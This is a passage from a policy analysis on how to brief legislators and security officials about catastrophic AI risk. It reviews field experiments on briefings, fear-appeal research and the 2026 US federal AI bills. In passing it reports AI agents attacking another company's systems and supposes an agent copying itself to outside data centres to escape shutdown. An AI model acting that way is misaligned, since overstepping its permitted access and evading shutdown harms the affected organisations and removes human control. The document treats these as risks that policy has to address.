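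Comparing states would help separate these explanations, because every legislature heard about the same incidents at the same time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts California, New York and Illinois as the three states with laws on frontier models. If those three adopt stronger rules sooner than similar states without such laws, the modest laws probably helped. If their legislators keep saying that the existing law is enough, ControlAI's worry looks justified. States that act first probably care more about AI to begin with, and researchers would have to allow for that.

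The sources legislators use for the bills of 2027 would also help show whether SB 53 is producing evidence as its supporters hoped. It is if the bills draw on documents that companies filed under the law, but not if they draw only on news stories and voluntary disclosures. Companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI didn't use SB 53 to resist tougher rules in August, but a company that expects such rules anyway has good reason to ask for them early and help write them.

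## What do experiments on legislators show?

No one can observe what would have happened in 2026 without SB 53, or how ControlAI's campaign would have gone without its meetings. A field experiment addresses this problem by randomly selecting which officials receive a briefing. If the briefed officials later behave differently from the rest by more than chance would explain, the briefing is the likely cause.

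Researchers have run several such experiments on legislators and mayors. One was about AI, but it measured interest in the subject, which is easier to win than support for a policy.

### Emails about AI

In late 2021 two researchers at Purdue University, Schiff and Schiff, worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the US, inviting them to a webinar that December. They used three types of email, each with one version about economic competition and one about ethics. The first type told a story, such as the growing competition between the US and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The second gave neutral facts and a fact sheet, and the third, the control, only described the think tank.

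The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if ten offices in every hundred had responded to the control email, about thirteen would have responded to either of the others. In both parties, ethics attracted as much interest as competition did. Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, and so did legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws.

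One person's story seems to get a busy office's attention about as well as a fact sheet does. But a legislator sacrifices nothing by clicking on a link, and a firm opponent of regulation might click out of curiosity. The stories, sent a year before ChatGPT's release, were about wrongful arrest and foreign competition. A briefer who talks about extinction may get a different response. Party politics may also matter more now. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and followed debates in three states to study how partisanship takes hold in a field that at first looked bipartisan.

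In a Danish experiment reported in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, Senninger and Seeberg (2024) emailed more than 6,000 candidates for local councils about four weeks before an election, offering a report on climate change or schools. Statistics on the problem drew 26.9% of candidates and public opinion drew 26.5%. News coverage and rival parties' statements drew slightly fewer, though the researchers had expected rival parties' statements to interest candidates most. The differences were only a few percentage points, too small to justify rebuilding a presentation around them, but they give some reason to bring a poll as well as a list of worried experts.

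### Seventy-six meetings about veterans

Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, got closer to measuring support by working as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans. In 2015 he briefed members of a southern state's lower house on bills that their colleagues had already introduced. He prepared material on 16 bills and randomly chose four for each of 76 legislators (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). None of them refused a meeting. Each meeting lasted about 15 minutes, and he left a one-page report on each bill explaining the problem, the cost and the change in the law.

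Because he chose the bills at random, he could compare the same legislator's behaviour on bills he had and hadn't briefed them on. He measured cosponsorship, which is when a legislator publicly adds their name to a bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of those he hadn't.

At that rate, a briefer wins about one extra cosponsor for every twenty briefings on a bill. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer describes this as talking to twenty legislators to convince one. That ratio applies when each meeting covers a single bill. His own meetings each covered four, so he gained about one cosponsorship for every five meetings.

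Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, so he was informing them without asking for anything. But every bill was a finished proposal, and a legislator who liked one could support it the same day. The result suggests that an explanation can be enough to get legislators to act if they already have a suitable action to take, so it does not fully support either side of the debate about briefing.

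He also checked whether he had merely drawn attention to bills that legislators would otherwise have missed. If so, the effect should have been smaller for bills that reached the floor, where everyone hears about them. It was about the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for bills that died earlier (5.2 points).

The briefings worked best on legislators who often cosponsored other bills by the same member. Among legislators who did so at an average rate, 10.7% cosponsored after a briefing, compared with 5.1% without one. The briefings had little effect on those who rarely did so. This is similar to what Hall and Deardorff would predict, since they expect outside help to have the most effect on allies. This comparison between legislators is weaker than the main one because Zelizer couldn't assign their sympathies at random.

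One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer's briefings pointed out. The sponsor later corrected the bill and appealed for cosponsors on the floor, but legislators who had heard about the error were still about 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. These numbers are shaky because they come from a single bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards. Still, handing over a rough draft to fix later is risky, because a bad first impression can remain after the error is corrected.

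All these bills were meant to help veterans, a goal few politicians oppose. The legislature also had part-time members, few staff and no veterans' lobbyists. A frontier AI bill in Congress would have well-paid opponents, and legislators would already have plenty of advice.

### Does a briefing spread?

Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 with 16 new bills, partly to learn whether legislators pass on what they hear in briefings. Most legislators shared an office suite with one or two colleagues. He randomly assigned the briefings so that no two legislators in the same suite were briefed on the same bill, then looked at what the unbriefed suitemates did.

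When he pooled the two years, a briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 percentage points. Having a briefed officemate raised it by 3.5 points, which is 79% of the direct effect. He put this ratio at about 60% in the podcast, but both ratios come from uncertain estimates, so the difference between them isn't very meaningful. Legislators who were briefed and also had a briefed officemate were 11.8 points more likely to cosponsor, which suggests that hearing about a bill twice helps.

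The effect spread between officemates only on bills that reached the floor. In a short account of the work, Zelizer adds that the spread appeared several weeks after the briefings, as if legislators were watching and copying their officemates. He published the study as *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019).

If AI briefings spread in the same way, counting only the people who attend understates a campaign's effect. But officemates chose each other, and none shared a suite with a member of the other party. A briefer who wants support from both parties would have to start by briefing legislators in both.

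### The same facts from a lobbyist

In another part of the 2016 experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues and knew many of the legislators gave some of them the same information that the caucus staffer gave to others. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, report that his briefings had no detectable effect. They conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and trust it more from a nonpartisan staffer.

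The explanation about trust is plausible, and the 2015 result supports it a little, but this experiment doesn't establish it. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer had briefed them on, compared with 16.3% in the control group, but by chance the staffer had drawn more of the popular bills. After the researchers allowed for this, the staffer's estimated effect fell to 4.0 percentage points (standard error 3.1). The campaigner's was −1.2 points (standard error 2.1). An estimate is usually within about two standard errors of the true value, so the staffer's true effect that year could easily have been zero, and so could the difference between the two messengers.

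The other three experiments took place in a northern state with a full-time legislature. In 2016 and again in 2017, a private college's lobbyist emailed more than 200 legislators and asked them to tweet their support for two items in the state budget, student aid and building grants. Each legislator also received a one-page research report on one of the two items, chosen at random. In 2016, legislators tweeted support for 1.4% of the items they had a report on and 2.9% of the others. In 2017, the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%. These gaps are well within the range of chance, so the reports had no detectable effect.

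In 2018 the well-connected president of a colleges' association emailed 96 legislators economic forecasts and a clear, easy request to tweet about student aid. Another 100 legislators got no email. Nobody in either group tweeted about student aid.

Emails are easy to ignore, and a tweet may be a poor measure of what a legislator does in private. Dozens of colleges were also lobbying on student aid in 2018, so one more message may not have mattered. Camp and colleagues note that all four experiments came late, when the bills were largely settled, and that lobbyists may have more influence while legislators are drafting a bill. That possibility matters for AI briefers, who often meet with an office long before it has a bill.

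Requests have worked better in other experiments. Zelizer cites Bergan (2009), who found that emails from a grassroots campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill made legislators 8 to 14 percentage points more likely to vote for it. Camp and colleagues describe another experiment, in which lobbying a legislator's staffer changed the legislator's position only if the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner. The success of a request seems to depend heavily on who makes it and where.

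### Twenty-five bills and a car seat

Zelizer also tested whether legislators persuade each other. First-term members of both parties each listed at least two bills they were willing to present at a meeting of their caucus, and he randomly chose one of each member's bills for discussion. Only nine members attended, which left 25 bills, nine of them chosen for discussion.

Attending members of the other party cosponsored 38% of the bills drawn for discussion, compared with 10% of those not drawn. A summary of his later article, *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*, describes two such experiments, in which discussion roughly doubled support among caucus members.

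Discussion didn't noticeably change what happened to the bills. In the first experiment, the bills drawn for discussion were 5 percentage points less likely to pass, with a standard error of 18 points, so the true effect could be anything from a large decrease to a large increase. The experiments were far too small to show whether support helps a bill.

Such support can disappear quickly, as it did for one bill that was not part of the draw. A Democrat told the caucus about a plan to require booster seats for children up to the age of twelve, and a Republican there signed on. Two-thirds of the house voted for it. Then conservative activists attacked it as government interference in parenting, and legislators recalled it from the governor's desk and killed it, with two-thirds now opposed. The Republican withdrew his name. The caucus discussion had not prepared members for these objections.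 A lawmaker who has heard only about the dangers of AI may be just as unprepared when a local employer complains.

### Brazilian mayors and a letter about taxes

The best evidence that information can change an actual policy comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with an association of municipalities at its convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. An instructor explained that a reminder letter gets more people to pay their taxes, presented the studies supporting this and showed an example letter. The mayors took home a printed brief.

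Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of the control group used reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the evidence is only just strong enough to take seriously. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the average increase across everyone invited was about 4 points. A campaign that measures its effect per meeting should also account for the people who decline to meet.

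Sending a letter costs little, a mayor can do it without asking a legislature, and nobody campaigns against it. Few requests about catastrophic AI risk are this easy to act on, though some come close, such as asking an agency to run a test or share a warning. The mayors also learned about a specific policy and how to carry it out, so supporters of concrete proposals can reasonably cite the result as evidence for their approach.

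The experiment doesn't show which part of the session produced the effect. Hjort and colleagues admit that a bare recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well. But they found that mayors and their tax officials had more accurate beliefs about the letters over a year later, which suggests that they had absorbed the evidence. No group of mayors heard only that unpaid taxes were a serious problem, so the experiment didn't test a briefing without a proposal.

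### Fear with and without advice

Psychologists have tested something closer to that, mostly on the general public and mostly about health. In a typical experiment, some people read a frightening message about smoking or a disease, and others read a milder one. Some versions include advice on how to avoid the danger. Researchers call this an efficacy message, because it tells people that the advice works and that they can follow it.

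*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers covering about 27,000 people. Frightening messages had a modest effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by a little under a third of a standard deviation. They worked better when they also told people that they could follow the advice or that following it would help, and when the advice was to do something once instead of repeatedly. The paper found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

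Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, were stricter, including only experiments that varied both the threat and the advice and then measured what people did. In this much smaller set, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to think they could deal with it.

Both reviews support giving people something to do, but they differ on the effect of leaving it out. Tannenbaum and colleagues' evidence suggests that a briefer who only describes the danger will have less effect but is unlikely to do harm, while Peters and colleagues' evidence suggests that the briefer may have no observable effect.

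Officials do seem to share some of the public's habits of mind. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues showed Brazilian officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. Like people in laboratory experiments, the officials paid too little attention to a study's size. One study was about eleven times as large as another, but officials gave it less than twice the relative weight. On average, they did not favour results that confirmed their existing beliefs, although other researchers have found that politicians read the same facts differently depending on their party.

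The health research on fear is harder to apply to legislators. A smoker who quits protects their own lungs, while a legislator who cosponsors an AI bill makes a tiny contribution to everyone's safety and may suffer politically for it. An efficacy message tells people that they can do what is asked and that doing it will help, but a request to an official may meet only one of these conditions. For example, an official can easily sign a statement but may doubt that it will help, while a worldwide ban on superintelligence might help a great deal but is beyond the power of a single backbencher. The health research gives people who brief policymakers a reason to look for a request that meets both conditions, though its estimates of how much difference this makes probably don't apply to a parliament.

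### The missing comparison

None of these field experiments gave two groups of officials the same briefing and then made a request of only one group. The table shows what each group received.

| Experiment | One group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| AI emails, 2021 | Story or facts, with a webinar invitation | Description of the think tank, with a webinar invitation |
| Veterans briefings, 2015 | Information about a bill, no request | No briefing on that bill |
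| College emails, 2016 and 2017 | Information and a request | The request alone |
| College emails, 2018 | Information and a request | Nothing |
| Brazilian mayors, 2016 | Evidence for a policy and an example letter | No session |

A briefer on AI risk needs to know whether adding a request to information makes a difference. The college emails of 2016 and 2017 come closest to testing this, but they tested the effect of adding information to a request.

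### A trial that could settle it

Suppose an organization offers briefings on catastrophic AI risk to state legislators across the US. It assigns whole offices to one of two groups, since colleagues talk, and sends everyone the same invitation so that the same kinds of people accept in both. The first half hour of every meeting is identical. The briefer then opens an envelope to learn whether to name a bill and ask the legislator to support it, or to answer questions and offer to come back. Because the briefer doesn't know the ending until then, they can't explain the danger more eagerly in meetings that will end with a request.

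The outcome has to be something both groups can do, so two weeks later every legislator gets the same letter from the bill's sponsor, inviting them to add their name. Researchers count the names after three months. The trial therefore compares asking at once with asking later, which is closer to the choice most briefers face than asking versus never asking.

Supporters of building understanding would object that a signature is the kind of shallow result they distrust. To test this, the researchers could return after a year, show each legislator a version of the bill without its most important power, and ask whether they would accept it. If the group that heard a request early signs more often but also accepts the weakened bill more often, both sides will have been partly right.

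ControlAI's sign-up rate was about 33% early in its British campaign and over 48% later, which gives a rough idea of the range to plan for. To tell those two rates apart, the number of briefings needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ (0.48 − 0.33)²

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.471 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 164

The 1.96 means that if the request makes no difference, the researchers will wrongly report one only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The middle term measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference they hope to find.

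The whole trial would need about 330 briefings, roughly twice as many as ControlAI held in Britain in sixteen months. A smaller effect would take far more briefings to detect. If the request raised sign-ups only from 33% to 38%, the same formula gives about 1,430 briefings per group. Britain has only 650 MPs, so a trial that size would have to take place in the American states, which have about 7,300 legislators. Assigning whole offices would require somewhat more briefings, because officemates tend to act alike.

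These experiments can't show whether a request helps a bill become law, because the legislators who heard the request and those who didn't sit in the same legislatures. Whether the bill passes or fails, the outcome is the same for both groups. Kroeger's study of sponsored bills in California could compare how often they passed only because it covered thousands of bills.

The researchers could assign whole states instead, with requests in 25 and plain briefings in the other 25. But if one state in ten would have passed the bill anyway, a trial this small could reliably detect the effect of the request only if it raised that to about four in ten. No experiment on briefings has found an effect close to that size. A governor's veto, a change of majority or one frightening incident could also decide the outcome in several states at once, whatever the briefers had said.

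## How does the answer change with the moment and the audience?

A frightening incident could ruin an experiment on briefings, but it may also get a stalled bill moving. The political scientist John Kingdon described how this happens in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on 247 interviews with people working on federal health and transport policy.

### Kingdon's three streams

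Kingdon thought problems, proposals and politics develop mostly separately. Officials notice a problem when something goes wrong or a statistic gets worse. Researchers, staffers and lobbyists work on proposals, sometimes for years and often without anyone asking. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when the three come together, and somebody has to be there to connect them.

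Around 1970, for example, the Nixon administration was looking for a way to control the rising cost of Medicare and Medicaid. Paul Ellwood, a doctor from Minnesota, proposed prepaid health plans, which he called health maintenance organisations. Officials took up the idea, and in 1973 Congress passed a law to encourage such plans.

Policy windows close quickly because the news moves on, the interested officials change jobs, or Congress passes something and feels it has dealt with the matter. A good proposal usually takes longer to develop than a window stays open, so briefers should draft in quiet periods and present the draft when policymakers are paying attention.

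Kingdon found that besides drafting proposals, advocates spend years "softening up" the people who matter, using speeches, papers and even bills with no chance of passing to get them used to an idea. Much of that work is awareness-raising, and it also has to happen before the window opens.

The theory is hard to test, because people often recognise a window only afterwards. If a bill fails, its supporters can always say that the politics weren't ready. Still, federal interest in AI safety fell in 2025 and rose sharply in 2026, so we can at least check whether the proposals that got attention were the ones people had already prepared.

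### After the Paris summit

The series of summits that began at Bletchley Park had dropped "Safety" from its name by February 2025, when it met in Paris as the "AI Action Summit". The American vice-president, JD Vance, told attendees that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers advice for such periods in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. One option is to raise interest by making better arguments to officials or the public. Another is to take officials' interest as fixed and look for policies that reduce AI risk while serving goals they already have. A government that cares mainly about growth may still pay to track what AI can do, because that also helps it spot useful applications. One that cares about security may prepare for AI-assisted attacks on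 power grids. People can also write blueprints for regulation that can't pass yet and keep them until an incident creates support for it, as Kingdon advises.

Whittlestone wants different organisations to pursue all three at once, since few could do so alone. The second option requires that the policy really serve the other goal. A briefer who talks about power grids only as a way to regulate superintelligence is close to being one of Pielke's stealth advocates.

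Interest in AI policy varied by place in 2025. California passed SB 53 seven months after the Paris summit, and CSIS sees signs of agreement on published safety frameworks despite the change in political mood. A briefer who found no support in Washington that year could have taken the same draft to a state capital.

Some policy windows also open on a schedule, as Kingdon noted. Congress passes a defence bill every year, and according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the one it passed that month covered how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. One provision required the Defense Department to set up a committee on AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence. These predictable windows suit small, finished texts, because the bill will pass whether or not it includes the briefer's paragraph.

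### The alarm of September 2026

Bullock dates the change in mood to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to find software flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". Anyone worried about lock-in would be wary of that advice, particularly from a company the law would cover.

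Within a week, members of Congress were promoting bills they already had. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes three. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, writing that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. They had introduced it in September 2025, two years after their one-page framework and in the middle of the quiet period. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had their kill switch bill, and Obernolte and Trahan had the FRONTIER Act. Kingdon would expect this, since the first proposals to benefit were already finished.

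Other senators started late. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the bill might appear the following week, and people close to the talks considered it the only realistic chance of a law before the November elections. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. No such law passed before the elections, and the negotiators' bill was not among the three serious bills that Transformer counted in December.

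But the finished bills didn't pass either. Speaker Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Solender points out that the parties now cooperate most often in crises, and that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure and semiconductors after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. In September 2026 Congress had a recognised problem and several drafts, but the people who controlled the timetable didn't want a vote. A briefer who has spent years preparing a draft may still have no influence over whether it gets one.

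### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders used both approaches within eight days. On 16 September he hosted a closed-door session for his fellow senators. The announced speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill.

Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. According to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Barrett's *Sanders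 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) notes that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act at the same time.

Unlike a campaign statement, the bill has to define what it forbids. The Associated Press summarises its definition of superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first part raises the question of which abilities count, because current models already beat most people at some kinds of thinking and not at others. The second part describes the danger better, but a regulator would need to recognise such a system before anyone had finished building it. Objections like these help supporters of a ban by showing what the next draft has to settle.

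The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It may still help with what Kingdon calls "softening up", because members have now had to say whether they would support a ban, and later sponsors can start from its text.

### Three bills by December

In early December, Hashim and colleagues compared the three main federal proposals in *Transformer*. They found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance.

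| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Binding federal safety standards and power to block release |

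Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It is also the first to deal directly with AI that speeds up its own development. Under the bill, the federal testing centre, CAISI, could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. But apart from the emergency power to halt a model, most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

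The strongest text came after attention had arrived, which counts against the advice to draft in quiet periods. A bill finished in 2025 would probably have included little about automated research or agents breaking into other companies. California's SB 53 had this problem, because its definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack. A draft prepared long in advance saves time, but it may address the previous crisis. It seems wiser to prepare clauses and people who understand them, and to assemble the final text when the problem is clearer.

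The sponsors also gave outsiders a chance to comment. On 19 November they published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and Beyer said they were still seeking comments from experts on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft text followed on 2 December. Trahan also released a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, before the full text, according to Targeted News Service. An office at that stage can use a page explaining why an 18-month delay is dangerous and how to shorten it, but has little use for a rival bill or an introduction to the risks.

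The sponsors will have to introduce all of these bills again when a new Congress begins in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress that month. LaCasse reports that House Democrats have been preparing a select committee on AI with the power to issue subpoenas, though members of existing committees may resist losing authority to it. The new committee would be a more obvious place to send AI bills, but the president could still veto any that a Democratic Congress passed.

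### Where the provisions came from

Congress doesn't record outside authors the way California does, so most of their influence on these bills is impossible to prove, though there is some evidence of it for a few provisions.

California's law shaped the FRONTIER Act through an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft also covered subjects such as content moderation and layoffs caused by AI, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by FPF, a privacy think tank. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The sponsors then took the part on frontier models out of the 269-page draft and introduced it alone, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that Politico found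 the language of Anthropic's leaked bill also mirrored California's laws, including SB 53.

Independent verification organisations have a longer history outside government. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The nonprofit Fathom later promoted a version of the idea, and in September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which directs a state agency to designate such organisations. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the July version of the FRONTIER Act for using "a competitive market of independent verifiers". His praise doesn't show that Fathom wrote the clause. The idea went from an academic paper to two federal bills within seven years, which is roughly how Kingdon says proposals mature.

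The proposal to put monitors inside AI companies moved much faster. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called it one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, after four years of learning about AI from experts and companies. In December the House bill took up the idea, but Schiff's own bill did not. So the suggestion circulated widely, and a briefer who had given it only to Schiff would have misjudged who would use it.

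By comparison, the coalition letter that ARI signed in September contained no bill text. It asked Congress to set binding standards, require independent evaluations, and leave states free to go further. Less than three months later, all three main bills required evaluations and none overrode stronger state laws, though only some would make the government's standards binding. Many others were asking for the same things, so the letter may have changed nothing. Still, it suggests that in a busy period, when offices are already drafting, clear conditions may be as useful as a complete bill.

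### Does detail divide the parties?

A general warning about AI can win support from both parties, while a specific bill forces them to argue about regulation, cost and the size of government. If the details of an early proposal turn AI safety into one party's cause, the proposal could do lasting damage even if it never passes.

Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 to find where AI becomes a partisan issue. They found wide agreement on general questions. About 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no clear difference between the parties, and 96% supported managing it carefully. The parties divided over methods. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Support for building the government's capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. Both parties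 showed similar support for making companies assess the risks of some products.

Only about 2% of legislators answered, and they did so before ChatGPT existed. The researchers also followed four state laws on particular uses of AI, which give a better idea of what happens to a real bill:

- In Idaho, a Republican's bill on software that judges whether defendants should await trial in jail first required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that the bias existed. The sponsor dropped the requirement and kept a duty to open the software to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.
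- Illinois passed a law in 2019 requiring employers to get consent before using AI to assess video interviews, with support from both parties. When legislators proposed in 2021 that some employers also report applicants' race, a group of Republicans voted against it.
- In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.
- A year later Colorado restricted facial recognition in schools and policing. This was a tougher kind of rule, but it got more Republican votes. Six academics had testified for it, and the industry opposing it was poorly organised.

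Jacobson and colleagues suggest that vagueness can help get a first law passed, though it may make the law harder to carry out. They also warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party supports a weak rule as a first step and the other supports it to avoid anything stronger. The same could be true of a statement on extinction signed by members of every party.

Idaho's final bill was quite specific and passed unanimously, so the cases don't show that detail itself divides people. The fights began when a detail connected AI to an older dispute, especially over race or the burden on business. A briefer can therefore be precise about testing or incident reports while avoiding examples that raise older disputes. Military examples need care, since 65% of the Democrats but only 29% of the Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits.

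The federal bills of 2026 give mixed evidence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was very detailed and had three sponsors from each party. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, one of the Republicans, approving of its focus on a handful of companies. The revised version drops the limits on stronger state laws and has lost Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. The kill switch bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill each have sponsors from both parties. The SAFE AI Act goes further than FRONTIER and still has the support of Maloy, a Utah Republican, who likes that it leaves room for states to set their own safeguards. That room for states may win the bill more support than softer requirements would.

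A briefer worried about polarisation should look for the clause the other party can't accept and ask whether the proposal works without it. Delaying specific proposals does little to prevent polarisation once other people have begun introducing bills.

### What a security official can do

A legislator can introduce a bill, question a company in public or add a paragraph to the defence bill. Model legislation is the wrong document to bring to someone in an intelligence agency or a defence ministry, who can do none of these things but may control a budget, a team of analysts and access to secrets.

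Suitable requests use powers the official already has. An intelligence agency could estimate how close foreign developers are to automating AI research, and how easily a spy could steal an American model. A defence department could pay for classified tests of whether models can help design weapons. A national security council could run an exercise in which an AI agent copies itself from a company's servers to data centres in several countries, to find out who has the power to shut it down and how quickly. The Trump administration was still discovering some of its options when it used export controls against Fable 5 in June 2026.

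These asks depend less on a policy window because security agencies exist partly to plan for disasters that may never happen, so they can study a danger that voters aren't discussing. The asks also suit an official who is uncertain, since each produces information that helps with the next decision. A briefer usually knows less than the official about foreign programmes, and can often help more by asking a precise question than by offering an answer.

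The executive branch can impose duties quickly too. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House SI Force, Trump's task force on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would need 18 months. But the next president can drop the task force's demands, while repealing a law would require another vote.

Secrecy is the main drawback. If a classified test finds that a model is dangerous, legislators may never hear of it, and the briefer won't. Security officials may also respond to a powerful technology by trying to get it first. The briefer can help reduce both problems by asking for an unclassified summary for the relevant committees, and for the exercise to include loss of control alongside the actions of a foreign rival.

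### Gladstone's plan and RAND's questions

Two reports written for national security readers clearly illustrate the choice between proposals and questions. In November 2022, the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small company that advises governments, to study the security risks of advanced AI. The company spoke to more than 200 people and in March 2024 published *Defense in Depth*, an action plan of more than 200 pages.

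Gladstone's plan was specific. Congress would ban training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a new agency would set the limit. Companies training frontier models below that limit would still need the agency's permission. Officials would urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, with prison as a possible penalty. The plan also called for tighter controls on AI chips, more money for safety research, and better early warning and contingency planning inside government.

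Gladstone's report got a lot of press coverage, mostly about its warning that advanced AI might pose an extinction-level threat. It carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of the State Department or the US government. When *TIME* asked Gregory Allen of CSIS about the proposed ban on training models above a set compute limit, he said it was extremely unlikely to be adopted. Congress did not create the agency the report proposed. The Biden administration issued broad export controls on chips and some model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew them that May. There is no evidence that the controls came from Gladstone's plan.

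Much of the plan was outside its reader's authority. The State Department handles diplomacy and some exports, so it could not license American AI companies or ban their training runs. The early-warning and contingency measures were closer to what security officials could do, but these measures got little attention compared with a proposal to send people to prison. Publishing them separately might have given those officials something to start on.

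RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, took the other approach in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd set out five ways artificial general intelligence could threaten security. It might give one country a decisive weapon, shift the balance of power more gradually, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, or act on its own against human interests. The race to build it might also make countries unstable or lead them into war.

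Mitre and Predd offer these problems as a common vocabulary and a way to judge strategies, but don't recommend a particular law. Their most useful point is that a policy can help with one problem and worsen another. For instance, if the United States speeds up to keep China from getting a decisive weapon first, it may have less time to make its systems controllable and may give China a reason to speed up too.

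RAND later ran exercises in which participants played senior American officials during an AI crisis. That is a modest result, and an organisation can run its own exercises without persuading anyone. No law or new agency resulted from the paper. It asks for so little that it is hard to say what would count as failure, whereas Gladstone gave critics something definite to reject.
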